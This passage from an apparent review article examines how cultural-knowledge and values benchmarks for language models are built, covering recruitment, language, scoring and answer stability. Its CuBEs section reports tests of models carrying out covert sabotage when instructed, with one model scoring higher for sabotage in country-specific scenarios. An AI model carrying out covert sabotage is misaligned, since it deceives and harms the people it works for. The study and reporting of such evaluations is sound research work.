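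However, scores from these datasets can't be compared with one another. PaLM 2's merged score of 0.532 in KorNAT and GPT-4's 75.9% in IndoCulture don't show that models fit Indonesia better than Korea, because the KorNAT score measures agreement with divided opinion and the IndoCulture score counts right answers. Scores for different languages within IndQA can't be compared either. OpenAI warns that it is "not a language leaderboard", since each language has different questions. OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, which may put those models at the same disadvantage as CulturalBench's verifier.

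Lee, Kim and colleagues propose that other countries follow KorNAT's method with their own news and citizens. The procedure would then be the same everywhere and the questions would stay local, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable. Even a perfect model would score lower in a more divided country. Dividing each score by the highest possible score would help, and would give PaLM 2 85% on the merged score for Korea. But models could still score higher in one country because its newspapers had raised issues on which the majority view is easier to guess.

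A better design would use shared questions to compare countries and local questions to find what the shared ones miss. Without the shared questions, a local dataset is best used to compare models within one country or to check whether a new version of a model has improved there.

A locally built dataset can also give some of the country's people more influence than others. Graduates edited KorNAT's questions, and most of IndoCulture's writers had degrees. KorNAT does the most to limit graduates' influence, because thousands of other people determined its answers. But those people could only answer questions about issues that news companies and graduate editors had already chosen as important. The writers and checkers of the other datasets have more power because they also set the gold answers, so a model loses points if it agrees with the rest of the country instead of with them.

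## How recruitment choices change the measured skew

The datasets differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores alone how much recruitment matters. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes it easier to separate the choices, because it uses the same 500 questions in all 16 of its countries and regions. The questions are about everyday life, such as which street food people like and which holiday brings the whole family together. Five people from each place answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers each. The team then asked more than a dozen models the same questions and counted a reply as correct if it contained any of those people's answers.

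The table compares BLEnD with the other main datasets.

| Dataset | Population aimed at | Recruitment | Residence or nationality rule | People per country | Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Adults of each country | National surveys | Residents | Usually 1,000 or more | Local | Share choosing each answer |
| PRISM | People from all world regions | Prolific | Born and living there, with exceptions | 1 to 386 | English | Every rating kept |
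| Community Alignment | Users of generative AI | Data-labelling company | Based in the country | 505 to 1,192 | English and four others | Every choice kept |
| PLURAL | Adults of 20 countries | Existing national surveys | As in those surveys | 100 | English | Each person's answers kept |
| BLEnD | Natives of 16 places | Prolific for eight, direct for eight | More than half of life spent there | 40 to 119 (Prolific), 5 (direct) | Local and English | Any answer counts, or only the most common |
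| CulturalBench | Natives of 45 places | Prolific | Nationals who mostly lived there before 18 | 5 per question | English | Four of five must agree |
| CVQA | People who know the language and culture | Researchers' networks | None, but fluency required | About 2 per country-language pair | Local and English | A second annotator checks |
| KorNAT, values | South Koreans | Online platform | South Koreans | 6,174 | Korean | Share choosing each answer, weighted |
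| IndoCulture | Residents of eleven provinces | Hired by the researchers | Ten years in the province | 2 per province | Indonesian | Question dropped if the second writer gets it wrong |

### Which countries are included

Chiu and colleagues listed candidate regions for CulturalBench using population and numbers of native speakers, then kept only those where Prolific had at least ten active workers. The availability of Prolific workers therefore limited which cultures the benchmark could cover.

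BLEnD gives an idea of what such a limit can hide. Myung and colleagues used Prolific for the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico, China, Indonesia, Greece and Iran. They could not find enough people on such platforms for South Korea, North Korea, Algeria, Azerbaijan, West Java, Assam in India, northern Nigeria and Ethiopia, so they recruited five people directly in each. The table groups GPT-4's scores in the local languages by recruitment route.

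| Places | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight recruited through Prolific | 77.6% | Greece, 70.4% | United States, 83.2% |
| Eight recruited directly | 54.6% | Ethiopia, 25.9% | South Korea, 81.0% |
| All sixteen | 66.1% | Ethiopia, 25.9% | United States, 83.2% |

The gap between the best and worst scores is 57 points across all sixteen places. If the team had kept only the places it could reach through Prolific, the gap would have been 13 points, with the same model and replies. This follows from the published scores alone, so it holds whatever the reason for the low ones. Not every place where the team had to recruit directly scored low, since GPT-4 did very well in South Korea.

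The list of countries also affects how hard individual questions are. In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, most wrong options are answers people gave for other places, so adding a country can make a question about Spain harder or easier.

How participants are weighted can affect the measured skew as much as who is included. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their large American and British samples bias PRISM towards "two Western nations already over-represented in AI research". Residents of those two countries get 48% of the weight in an average over all participants, compared with about 6% if each country of residence counted equally. But PRISM's only participant from Iceland would then count as much as all 386 people living in the United States.

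### Online panel or direct recruitment

BLEnD's recruitment route affected how many people answered for each place. Prolific workers answered questions in batches of 30, so dozens of people contributed to each country's answers. Where recruitment was direct, the same five people answered all 500 questions, so one person with unusual habits could affect every topic. The five Ethiopians were all men, and the five people from Assam were all women.

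The lists of accepted answers were also longer for the Prolific countries, averaging 4.0 answers per question compared with 3.1 for the other places. A longer list is easier to match, so part of a country's score may depend on how varied its annotators' answers were.

When Myung and colleagues asked the questions in English, GPT-4 scored 70.0% for Indonesia but 55.7% for West Java, one of Indonesia's provinces. The gap doesn't obviously come from GPT-4 knowing less about West Java, because in IndoCulture it scored higher for West Java than its average across the eleven provinces. The length of the answer lists may help explain the gap, since Indonesia's had 4.25 answers per question and West Java's had 3.10.

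If each accepted answer gives the model the same independent chance of a match, GPT-4's 44.3% miss rate on the West Java questions would fall to 0.443^(4.25/3.10), or about 33%, with lists as long as Indonesia's. Its score would then be about 67%, which would account for most of the gap. That estimate is probably too high, because the extra answers tend to be rarer ones that a model is less likely to give. Longer lists also don't guarantee a high score, since GPT-4 scored only 54.1% in English on Assam, which had the longest lists.

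The two groups also differed in education. Of the 40 Indonesians recruited through Prolific, 19 had a master's degree or doctorate, while none of the five people from West Java did. BLEnD can't separate the effects of education, recruitment route and place.

A clean test of recruitment's effect would ask an online panel and a probability sample in the same country the same questions, then score the same models against both. None of the datasets in the table does this. The Pew Research Center comparison is the most direct evidence that how people are recruited changes their answers, but it covers only American adults and checkable facts. An effect on values is plausible, since more educated Europeans were closer to the models in Wightman and colleagues' study.

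How workers are paid may also influence their answers. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of research on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that workers with insecure incomes often give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing money. BLEnD's instructions warned people that the team might reject their work if they chose "I don't know" too often. Someone who guessed instead could add a wrong answer to the list of accepted answers. Reviewers from each country removed answers that made no sense, but they might have missed a believable guess.

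### Where the people have lived

BLEnD, CulturalBench and PRISM all tried to recruit people who know a country from experience, but their eligibility rules differed. A 30-year-old who had spent almost 15 years abroad could still qualify for BLEnD. The table shows how many of BLEnD's Prolific annotators had spent their whole lives in the country.

| Country | Always lived there |
|---|---|
| Greece | 86% |
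| Britain, Spain and Mexico | 76% each |
| United States | 55% |
| Iran | 8% |
| Indonesia | 5% |
| China | 2% (one person out of 59) |

More than half of the Chinese annotators had a master's degree or doctorate. Many had probably studied or settled abroad, although the published figures don't include where they were living when they took part.

Myung and colleagues could not fully apply the rule to North Korea, where three of the five annotators had spent less than half their lives. GPT-4 scored 49.3% on North Korea and 81.0% on South Korea, both in Korean, and it often answered questions about the North with answers that were right for the South. Some of the accepted answers may also describe the North as people remembered it, in which case a model with newer information could lose points for correct answers.

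BLEnD doesn't compare residents and emigrants from the same country, so it can't show how much living abroad affects the answers. Its other figures give no clear sign of a problem. The most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.21 out of five votes from Iranians and 3.25 from Mexicans, most of whom had never lived outside Mexico. The Chinese annotators chose "I don't know" less often than the British ones. But emigrants who left at about the same time could agree with one another about customs that have since changed.

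The problem is likely to be worse for values than for customs. Someone who left China ten years ago probably still knows which festival brings families together, but their views on marriage or religion may have changed since then, or may have differed from their neighbours' before they left.

### Different raters for the same items

The best evidence that the choice of people matters comes from studies in which different people rate the same items. In *Jury Duty*, five Americans and five people from mainland China gave the same pictures almost unrelated ratings, so the pictures can't explain the difference.

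D3, the dataset of offensive-text ratings, has far more raters. Cultural zone explained only about 5% of the variation in how strictly they rated, but an effect of that size can still matter. In most of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed, about one item in ten would count as unsafe only for raters from a single quarter of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A team that recruited from the other three quarters would label all those items safe.

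Annotators' race and gender can matter as well as their country. Munir and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. They also cite work from the Global South in which men's ratings of how safe a street feels did not reflect the risks women perceive. A sample with the right number of Indians but too few women could therefore misrepresent what Indians consider safe.

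The make-up of a national sample also mattered in PRISM's simulation, where all-male groups chose language models that suited the American sample as a whole less well.

### The majority answer or the full range

BLEnD and CulturalBench handle disagreement among respondents differently. On BLEnD's question about street food, all five Mexican respondents answered tacos, while in Britain kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each. In BLEnD's short-answer test, a model can give any of the three British answers and be marked correct. CulturalBench requires four of five people to agree, so tacos would pass but none of the British answers would.

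The most popular answer to a BLEnD question received 3.16 votes on average, fewer than the four CulturalBench requires. The average was 3.50 in South Korea and 2.78 in northern Nigeria, so CulturalBench's rule would probably remove more Nigerian questions than Korean ones. Some of the disagreement among annotators may come from asking the same questions everywhere. When asked for the most popular indoor sport in their country, three of the Ethiopian annotators said they didn't know.

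Munir and colleagues object to majority rules in general, arguing that majority voting treats real differences between people as errors. They screened almost 31,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and analysed 346 about how researchers choose annotators and handle disagreement. Their work is a review, not an experiment, so it does not measure how many points a majority rule adds to or takes from a model's score.

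BLEnD suggests that the effect on the ranking of cultures can be small, at least for knowledge. Its short-answer test accepts anything an annotator wrote, while its multiple-choice test counts only the most popular answer as correct. When both tests were in English, the models' average scores for each place correlated at 0.98 between the two. But the multiple-choice test left out questions on which no two people from a place agreed, so this comparison misses the most divided cases.

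The choice of scoring method matters more for values. KorNAT and GlobalOpinionQA give high scores to different kinds of answers, so a team using KorNAT's method and a team using GlobalOpinionQA's could survey the same Koreans and still disagree about which model better matches their values.

### English or the local language

BLEnD provides something close to an experiment on language, because the questions, the people and the model stay the same.

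| GPT-4's score for | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 79.0% | 67.9% |
| China | 77.3% | 70.9% |
| Assam | 49.1% | 54.1% |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9% | 37.7% |
| Ethiopia | 25.9% | 46.0% |

GPT-4's gap between Spain and Ethiopia is 53 points when the questions are in the local languages and 22 when they are in English. The language also changes which place scores lowest, from Ethiopia in the local languages to northern Nigeria in English. Changing the sample had the same effect in the invented example of countries A, B and C.

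Myung and colleagues found that the models generally did better in the local language when it had plenty of text online, such as Spanish or Chinese, and better in English when the local language had little, such as Amharic or Sundanese. One exception is GPT-4, which scored higher in Hausa, the language used for northern Nigeria, than in English.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. People wrote their answers in their own language, and reviewers translated them into English. Software then checked the models' replies for matching words. A Spanish dish can have several English names, so a correct English reply may not match the reviewers' translation. The software can also miss different forms of a word in a language such as Amharic, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge that it marked some correct answers wrong. BLEnD therefore shows that language changes the measured skew, but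 it doesn't show how much of the change reflects the models' knowledge.

### Do models know their home country best?

BLEnD and CulturalBench appear to contradict each other about models built outside the United States. BLEnD concludes that models from non-Western countries tend to do better on their own country. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat GPT-4 on China. Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 79.1% on South Korea, close to GPT-4's 81.0%, and beat GPT-4 on North Korea. CulturalBench concludes that local developers have no such advantage, because GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen and DeepSeek on East Asia and higher than Mistral, from France, on Western Europe.

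One figure in their argument seems to be a mistake. The text gives DeepSeek V3 a score of 61.3% on East Asia, but the full results list that score for DeepSeek R1 and 44.4% for V3. Both scores are below GPT-4o's 64.6%, so the conclusion doesn't change.

CulturalBench's main test is in English, so language is the obvious explanation for the conflict. Chiu and colleagues also had volunteers translate the 149 questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong into Chinese, so both datasets have scores in English and Chinese.

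| Test | Qwen | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD on China, in Chinese | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| BLEnD on China, in English | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| CulturalBench-Hard, in Chinese | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| CulturalBench-Hard, in English | 55.7% | 62.4% |
| CulturalBench-Easy, in Chinese | 79.9% | 87.9% |
| CulturalBench-Easy, in English | 85.9% | 90.6% |

BLEnD compares Qwen1.5-72B with GPT-4, and CulturalBench compares Qwen 2.5 72B with GPT-4o.

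Language explains most of the result on BLEnD. Qwen's lead on China was only about one point in Chinese, or roughly five questions, and in English it trailed GPT-4 by 4.0 points. That gap is only slightly smaller than its average English deficit of 5.5 points on the other 13 places that Myung and colleagues tested in both languages. In the local languages of those places, Qwen trailed GPT-4 by an average of 21 points. HyperCLOVA X also fell to 62.7% on South Korea in English, 7 points behind GPT-4. Both local models are clearly good at answering in their home language, but there is much less evidence that they have more knowledge of the country.

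Language can't explain why Qwen trailed GPT-4o on CulturalBench, since it did so in Chinese too. Moving from English to Chinese raised Qwen's BLEnD score by 11 points but lowered both of its CulturalBench scores. The type of task may be the reason. In BLEnD, a model has to name a food or holiday, and its answer is more likely to match the list of people's answers when it uses the language they wrote in. In CulturalBench, it only has to judge options written by others. The sample is also small, and the gap on the Hard version in Chinese is seven questions, which could easily be chance.

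CulturalBench's adversarial writing is a weaker explanation. In the pilot, people revised their questions to defeat GPT-3.5 Turbo. If this made the questions hardest for OpenAI's models, it would hurt GPT-4o and help Qwen, the opposite of what happened. But the revisions also made the pilot questions harder for other companies' models. Chiu and colleagues report a drop of 24% for Yi, a Chinese model. It is unclear whether they mean percentage points, but either way the drop is at least as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They did not include Qwen in this comparison, so the effect on it is unknown.

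The annotators are also unlikely to explain the conflict over China, because both teams recruited them through Prolific. The difference in model versions might explain it. CulturalBench used newer models from both companies, and OpenAI's may have improved more on Chinese subjects. Neither study tested the other's pair of models, so this remains a guess. CulturalBench didn't test HyperCLOVA X, so it doesn't contradict the result for that model.

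Much of the remaining conflict depends on how home advantage is defined. Chiu and colleagues asked whether Qwen beats GPT-4o, a stronger model overall. Compared with its own score on the whole Hard version, Qwen scored 12.1 points higher on East Asia, the largest such gain among the 29 models. OpenAI's o1 came next with 9.4, and GPT-4o gained 4.1. It is still uncertain whether Qwen has a home advantage, because only 59 of the 243 East Asian questions are about mainland China and its gain on the Easy version was an unremarkable 2.4 points. Mistral Large scored about 3 points lower on Western Europe than overall in both versions.

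Local training may have helped Qwen with East Asia without making it the best model for the region. On CulturalBench, GPT-4o has higher absolute scores in both languages, and those are the scores that matter to someone choosing a chatbot for users in China. A researcher testing whether local training data makes a difference would look at the gain relative to the model's other scores.

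## Whether cultural knowledge says anything about values

The chatbot with the best score on questions about China may still give advice that few people in China would want. Tests such as BLEnD and CulturalBench cover only customs and everyday life. A model can even answer factual questions about a country's values correctly, such as what most Egyptians think of divorce, and still give an unhappy wife in Cairo the same advice it would give one in Chicago.

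Researchers call a test valid if it measures what people use it to measure. A quiz about customs is a valid test of cultural knowledge if its answer key is correct. Using the score as evidence about values also requires assuming that models that know more about a culture weigh choices more like its members do.

### What a quiz score can rule out

The main argument for using knowledge tests to evaluate values is that nobody can respect a norm they don't know. In IndoCulture's example from North Sumatra, two people whose mothers share a clan name cannot marry. A chatbot that doesn't know this rule would help such a couple plan their wedding without mentioning the rule, even if it gave great weight to family and tradition. A low knowledge score is therefore a reasonable warning about how a model will treat people from that culture.

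A high score is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that knows the clan rule could use it to warn the couple or to help them deceive their relatives. Yao and colleagues asked participants in four Asian countries to answer twice, once for themselves and once for what their community expects. Language models simulating members of these communities nearly always gave answers closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values. One would expect this from a system that has learned a culture's most visible norms from text.

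Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. Both would get full marks on a quiz, and their scores would not show this difference in values.

Giving the same models a knowledge benchmark and a values survey, then correlating the scores, would test the assumption directly. A limited search found no study that reports such a correlation. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark* (2025) proposes scoring a community's values and common knowledge separately, following KorNAT. KorNAT's published results include both kinds of score for seven models, which allows a rough calculation. The correlation between school knowledge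 and the merged value score is 0.28. It rises to 0.84 without HyperCLOVA X, which scored highest on knowledge of Korea but avoided taking sides. Results from seven old models can't settle the question, and part of the 0.84 correlation may just reflect how well each model reads Korean.

Other evidence suggests that cultural knowledge and values are only loosely connected. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) checked whether models write more similar texts for countries with more similar values. The correlation was small and positive when the values came from Hofstede's dimensions, a set of national scores for traits such as individualism, but small and negative when they came from the World Values Survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) cites a finding by Adilazuarda and colleagues that training a model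 on World Values Survey data can damage its factual knowledge.

### CultureForest: from knowing a norm to using it

*CultureForest* tests whether models can apply norms in realistic situations. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from Cultural Atlas, an online guide whose descriptions experts have checked. One norm is that bargaining is an acceptable and common way to negotiate in Afghan business meetings. GPT-4.1 generated the questions, and people checked them. Each question comes in three versions:

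- In the easy version, the model picks one of four options, only one of which fits all three norms.
- In the medium version, it has to judge all four options correctly, as in CulturalBench-Hard.
- In the hard version, it writes its own reply. A small model trained for the purpose labels the reply as satisfying, violating or being neutral towards each norm, which earns 1, −1 or −0.5 points. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much. The final score runs from −100 to 100.

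| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 50.6% | 60 |

GPT-5.2's hard score of 51 means that its replies satisfied about two-thirds of the norms, were neutral towards nearly a third and violated fewer than 1%, so the hard scores are not percentages of right answers. The strong models lost most of their points by leaving norms out, and hardly any by breaking them. A model that lacks knowledge of a norm can therefore get the same score as one that avoids taking a position. A reply may also be sensible without touching on all three norms.

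The easy version resembles an ordinary knowledge quiz, and scores on it do little to predict which strong model will do best on the hard version. Across all 19 models tested, the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.52, largely because the five small models did badly on both. Among the 14 strongest models, it is −0.11. Those 14 all scored between 91% and 97% on the easy version, so a quiz of this kind can do little to distinguish them.

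*CultureForest* also measured knowledge of each norm directly. A model counted as knowing a norm if it called the norm true and its negation false. Models did better on the medium version when they knew at least two of the three norms, which supports the argument that knowledge is needed. But among the strong models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy despite knowing the fewest norms. In the Qwen3.5 family, knowing the norms made almost no difference to the two smallest models and helped only from the next size up. When the prompt stated all three norms, scores rose but the strong models stayed in roughly the same order.

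These results show that models often fail to apply their cultural knowledge, but not how much weight they give to a norm. The answer scored as correct always follows the norm Cultural Atlas describes, even though some Afghans, for example, presumably dislike bargaining. A test of values would have to put the norm in conflict with something else that matters, such as the user's own wishes, and compare the model's choice with the choices of people from the country.

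### X-Value: judging answers in 14 languages

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, a dataset for testing how models judge whether the values in an answer are acceptable. It contains 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and gender equality. The questions come from websites including Reddit, Quora and Zhihu. The answers come from the same sites and from language models, including uncensored ones likely to produce objectionable replies.

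Two native speakers of each language judged the answers, and a third settled disagreements. They first decided whether the issue had a recognised legal, scientific or ethical norm. If it did, the answer had to uphold the norm. If the issue was contested, the answer had to include the relevant viewpoints and respect local laws and feelings. An answer was unacceptable if it failed any of these checks or contained invented facts, insults or dangerous advice.

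Chen and colleagues tested ten leading models twice, once with only a definition of acceptable values and once with the annotators' checklist. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the annotators.

| Model and instructions | All answers | Acceptable answers | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, definition | 69.8% | 92.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2, checklist | 74.5% | 36.9% | 94.9% |
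| Claude Opus 4.5, definition | 69.9% | 93.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, checklist | 82.6% | 78.0% | 85.1% |

These figures imply that about 65% of the answers were unacceptable, so a judge that rejected everything would score 65%. With only the definition, the ten models did not do much better, scoring between 69% and 76%. The checklist raised their scores to between 74% and 83%, but it made GPT-5.2 reject most of the answers people had accepted.

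The instructions also changed which languages a model scored best in. With the definition, GPT-5.2 scored highest in Spanish (83.1%) and lowest in Chinese (56.7%). With the checklist, Chinese became its best language (79.1%) and Spanish its second worst (68.3%). Whether GPT-5.2 appears to understand Spanish speakers' values better than Chinese speakers' therefore depends on the prompt. One possible reason for the change is that a stricter judge does better in languages where more of the answers are unacceptable.

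The gold answers are not fully independent of the models either. Before the annotation, three models judged all the answers, and Chen and colleagues included some that all three had rejected among those the annotators saw. They considered a language's annotation satisfactory only if the native speakers also rejected more than 95% of these, so native speakers who sincerely disagreed with the models would have looked careless. Five models then rechecked the answers that people had accepted, and any answer that at least four objected to went back to the annotators. GPT-5.2 was one of the five and was later evaluated on the test.

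X-Value therefore shows how well models apply one standard of acceptable content in many languages. It is weaker evidence about whose values the models share, especially since it groups people by language, counting Mexicans and Spaniards as one population and Egyptians and Moroccans as another.

### CuBEs: the same behaviour in twelve countries

How a model behaves in conversation is closer to what users experience than how it judges someone else's answer. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested 13 models for six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including political bias, stereotyping and carrying out covert sabotage when told to. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the user in each conversation and also scored the behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). All the conversations were in English. Some were set in one of 12 countries, and others had no stated country.

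Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when the scenario named no country, but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries and scored 1.2 for Egypt. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored higher for sabotage when the scenario named a country, averaging 8.3 compared with 4.7 without one. Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests without a cultural setting can't predict how a model will behave for users around the world.

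Most of the other differences were less clear. Each score without a country is based on nine conversations. Of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, only 14 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero difference, though chance alone would produce about four. Five of the 14 concern political bias, but the scenarios for political bias changed subject along with the country. Those without a country dealt with American arguments between conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history. Claude may be less biased about Egyptian politics than about American politics, which is different from giving Egyptians and Americans different answers to the same question.

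To choose a judge, Ayad and colleagues recruited 60 people, five with ties to each of 12 countries, to read 31 short dialogues each. In one dialogue from the Philippines, a user suspects *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The chatbot names medical causes first but agrees to record a visit alongside the symptoms. Annotators judged whether the reply encouraged a delusion fully, partly or not at all. The dialogues covered 11 general questions like this, and only one question got the same majority answer in every country. Annotators for Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about stereotyping.

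Annotators often disagreed within countries too. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.10 in France. Each country's answer to a general question rests on about 14 labels, so majorities could differ between countries by chance. If 60% of people in every country would say yes and 40% would say no, 15 independent labels per country would produce the same majority in all 12 countries only about 6% of the time. Each country's annotators also read different dialogues, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted to their culture, so the texts could explain some of the differences.

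Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human majority on 67.7% of the dialogues. Ayad and colleagues argue that model judges tend to fall back on a single typical view and understate differences between countries, but they don't quantify this. Gemini's errors matter because it produced all the behaviour scores. A score of 1.2 for Egypt could mean that Claude was even-handed, or that Gemini missed bias in an Egyptian dispute.

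### Whether a model has stable values to measure

A survey can measure a model's values only if the model's answers depend mainly on the content of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for an option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

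A language model calculates the probability of each possible answer from the whole prompt, including the order and labels of the options. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can therefore lead to different answers. Asking for reasons also affects the rating, because the model then bases it on the reasons it has just written.

Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between job applicants. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the pairs. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Some measured values may therefore be much more stable than others.

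In their best-known example, Khan and colleagues tested an earlier claim, by Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning, since a person with a slight prejudice might also choose them. But the forced choice can't show that GPT-4o would act on a leaning when it can treat people equally.

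When the models were told to answer as people from particular countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. This comparison is probably too harsh on the models. National averages are close together because averaging hides disagreement within each country, while a model picks one option per question. An individual citizen's answers might also be far from every national average.

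Libovický found equally large effects with four small models and 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference from the national averages. The difference between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and the largest between any two of his countries, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. When one Mistral model was told to reason before answering and always gave its most likely response, its difference from the United States was 0.188, well above that between Germany and Iran. When he instead sampled responses according to their probabilities and averaged them, the difference fell to 0.022, roughly that between the United States and another Western country. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of responses per question, since that is closer to how people use chatbots.

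Nguyen and Ahmad separate random variation from the effect of wording, objecting that Khan and colleagues treat instability as a single phenomenon. GPT-4o's random variation exceeded the spread between models on six of their ten questions. Friendly and combative instructions both tended to move the models towards secular and self-expressive answers, so averaging over several tones would not cancel the effect. The models' exact positions were unreliable, but their general lean towards self-expression persisted. Khan and colleagues say that their own results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

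Even if a model's answers were stable, its behaviour might not match them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who compared three ways of asking models about their values. All three were sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the values they measured were only weakly related to what the models did in concrete scenarios.

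People show a similar gap. In a study by Yao and colleagues, participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a specific situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than independence in questions about law and justice, but gave independence about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices. A model could therefore match a country's survey answers perfectly and still give people there bad advice about marriage or work.

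## Who and what the datasets still leave out

Researchers have built hundreds of cultural datasets, but these can still miss the same countries, people and subjects. In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, 320 of which contributed a dataset. They think the field can now measure several cultural abilities well and should put more effort into improving models.

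### Countries that recur and countries that don't

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD from 16 to 33 pairs of language and place for a competition between research teams. The table shows the number of countries in that version and in three other datasets. Assam, West Java, northern Nigeria and the Basque Country count as parts of larger countries, and Taiwan counts separately.

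| Region | Extended BLEnD | *CultureForest* | PLURAL | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of Asia | 11 | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| United States and Canada | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 53 | 20 | 5 |

Europe appears 30 times in this table and sub-Saharan Africa ten times, although sub-Saharan Africa has far more people. Only the United States is in all four datasets, while China, France, India and Japan are in three. Together the four cover 74 countries and territories, but they leave out Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each have more than 100 million people. They also leave out the rest of Central Africa, and the only part of West Africa they cover is northern Nigeria. Other datasets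 fill some of these gaps. For example, CulturalBench has questions about Bangladesh.

The extension of BLEnD added five European languages, three Arab countries and four languages of Singapore, but no new places in sub-Saharan Africa. The dataset still covers only Ethiopia and northern Nigeria in that region.

A dataset can also include a country but give it little weight. *CultureForest* has 312 questions about New Zealand and 262 about Timor-Leste, but only 74 about China and 67 about Indonesia. In an average over all its questions, New Zealand therefore counts more than four times as much as China. The dataset has no questions about India, Nigeria or Brazil.

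One contributor can make coverage look wider than it is. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, and found that about 117 of them (2.7%) came from a single rater's interest in founding dates in Colombia. A count by country would show Colombia as well covered, but a model could answer all of those questions and know nothing else about the country. SimpleQA also requires English-language records to confirm each answer, so it can't include facts recorded only in another language.

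Zahra and colleagues also examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena. English was the language of 76.3% of the prompts, but of only an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Some of the English prompts probably came from people who speak another language at home, so the gap may overstate how many people are missing. But the site's rankings still mostly reflect how well models answer in English.

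### Where online panels run out

Prolific listed only 32 eligible workers for PRISM's Asian study, and CulturalBench faced a similar shortage in Bangladesh. The shortage may sustain itself, because people have little reason to stay on a platform that rarely offers them work, and researchers avoid countries where few people are active.

Quotas don't help when the pool has only 32 workers. Balancing three age groups, two sexes and two levels of schooling would mean filling 12 combinations, with an average of fewer than three workers for each. Some combinations, such as older women with little schooling, would probably have nobody.

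When Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD, they recruited people through Prolific for Japanese, French and Australian English. For languages with few speakers on the platform, they relied on "language leads", native speakers who each managed one language and recruited at least five people directly. The project paid recruits more than the local minimum wage.

Direct recruitment brought in speakers of Irish, Basque and Tamil, whom a panel could not have supplied in useful numbers. But the leads were all academics proficient in English, and the people they could reach probably had more schooling than average too, so direct recruitment did not necessarily reach a wider range of speakers.

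### Who is missing inside a country

Young, educated people supply a large share of the answers in many of these datasets, including CulturalBench, IndoCulture and Community Alignment. Even KorNAT's much larger sample had too few older people.

If a dataset leaves out older people, a model can match its "Korean" answer while disagreeing with most older Koreans. The omission matters most for questions that divide the generations, as some of KorNAT's did.

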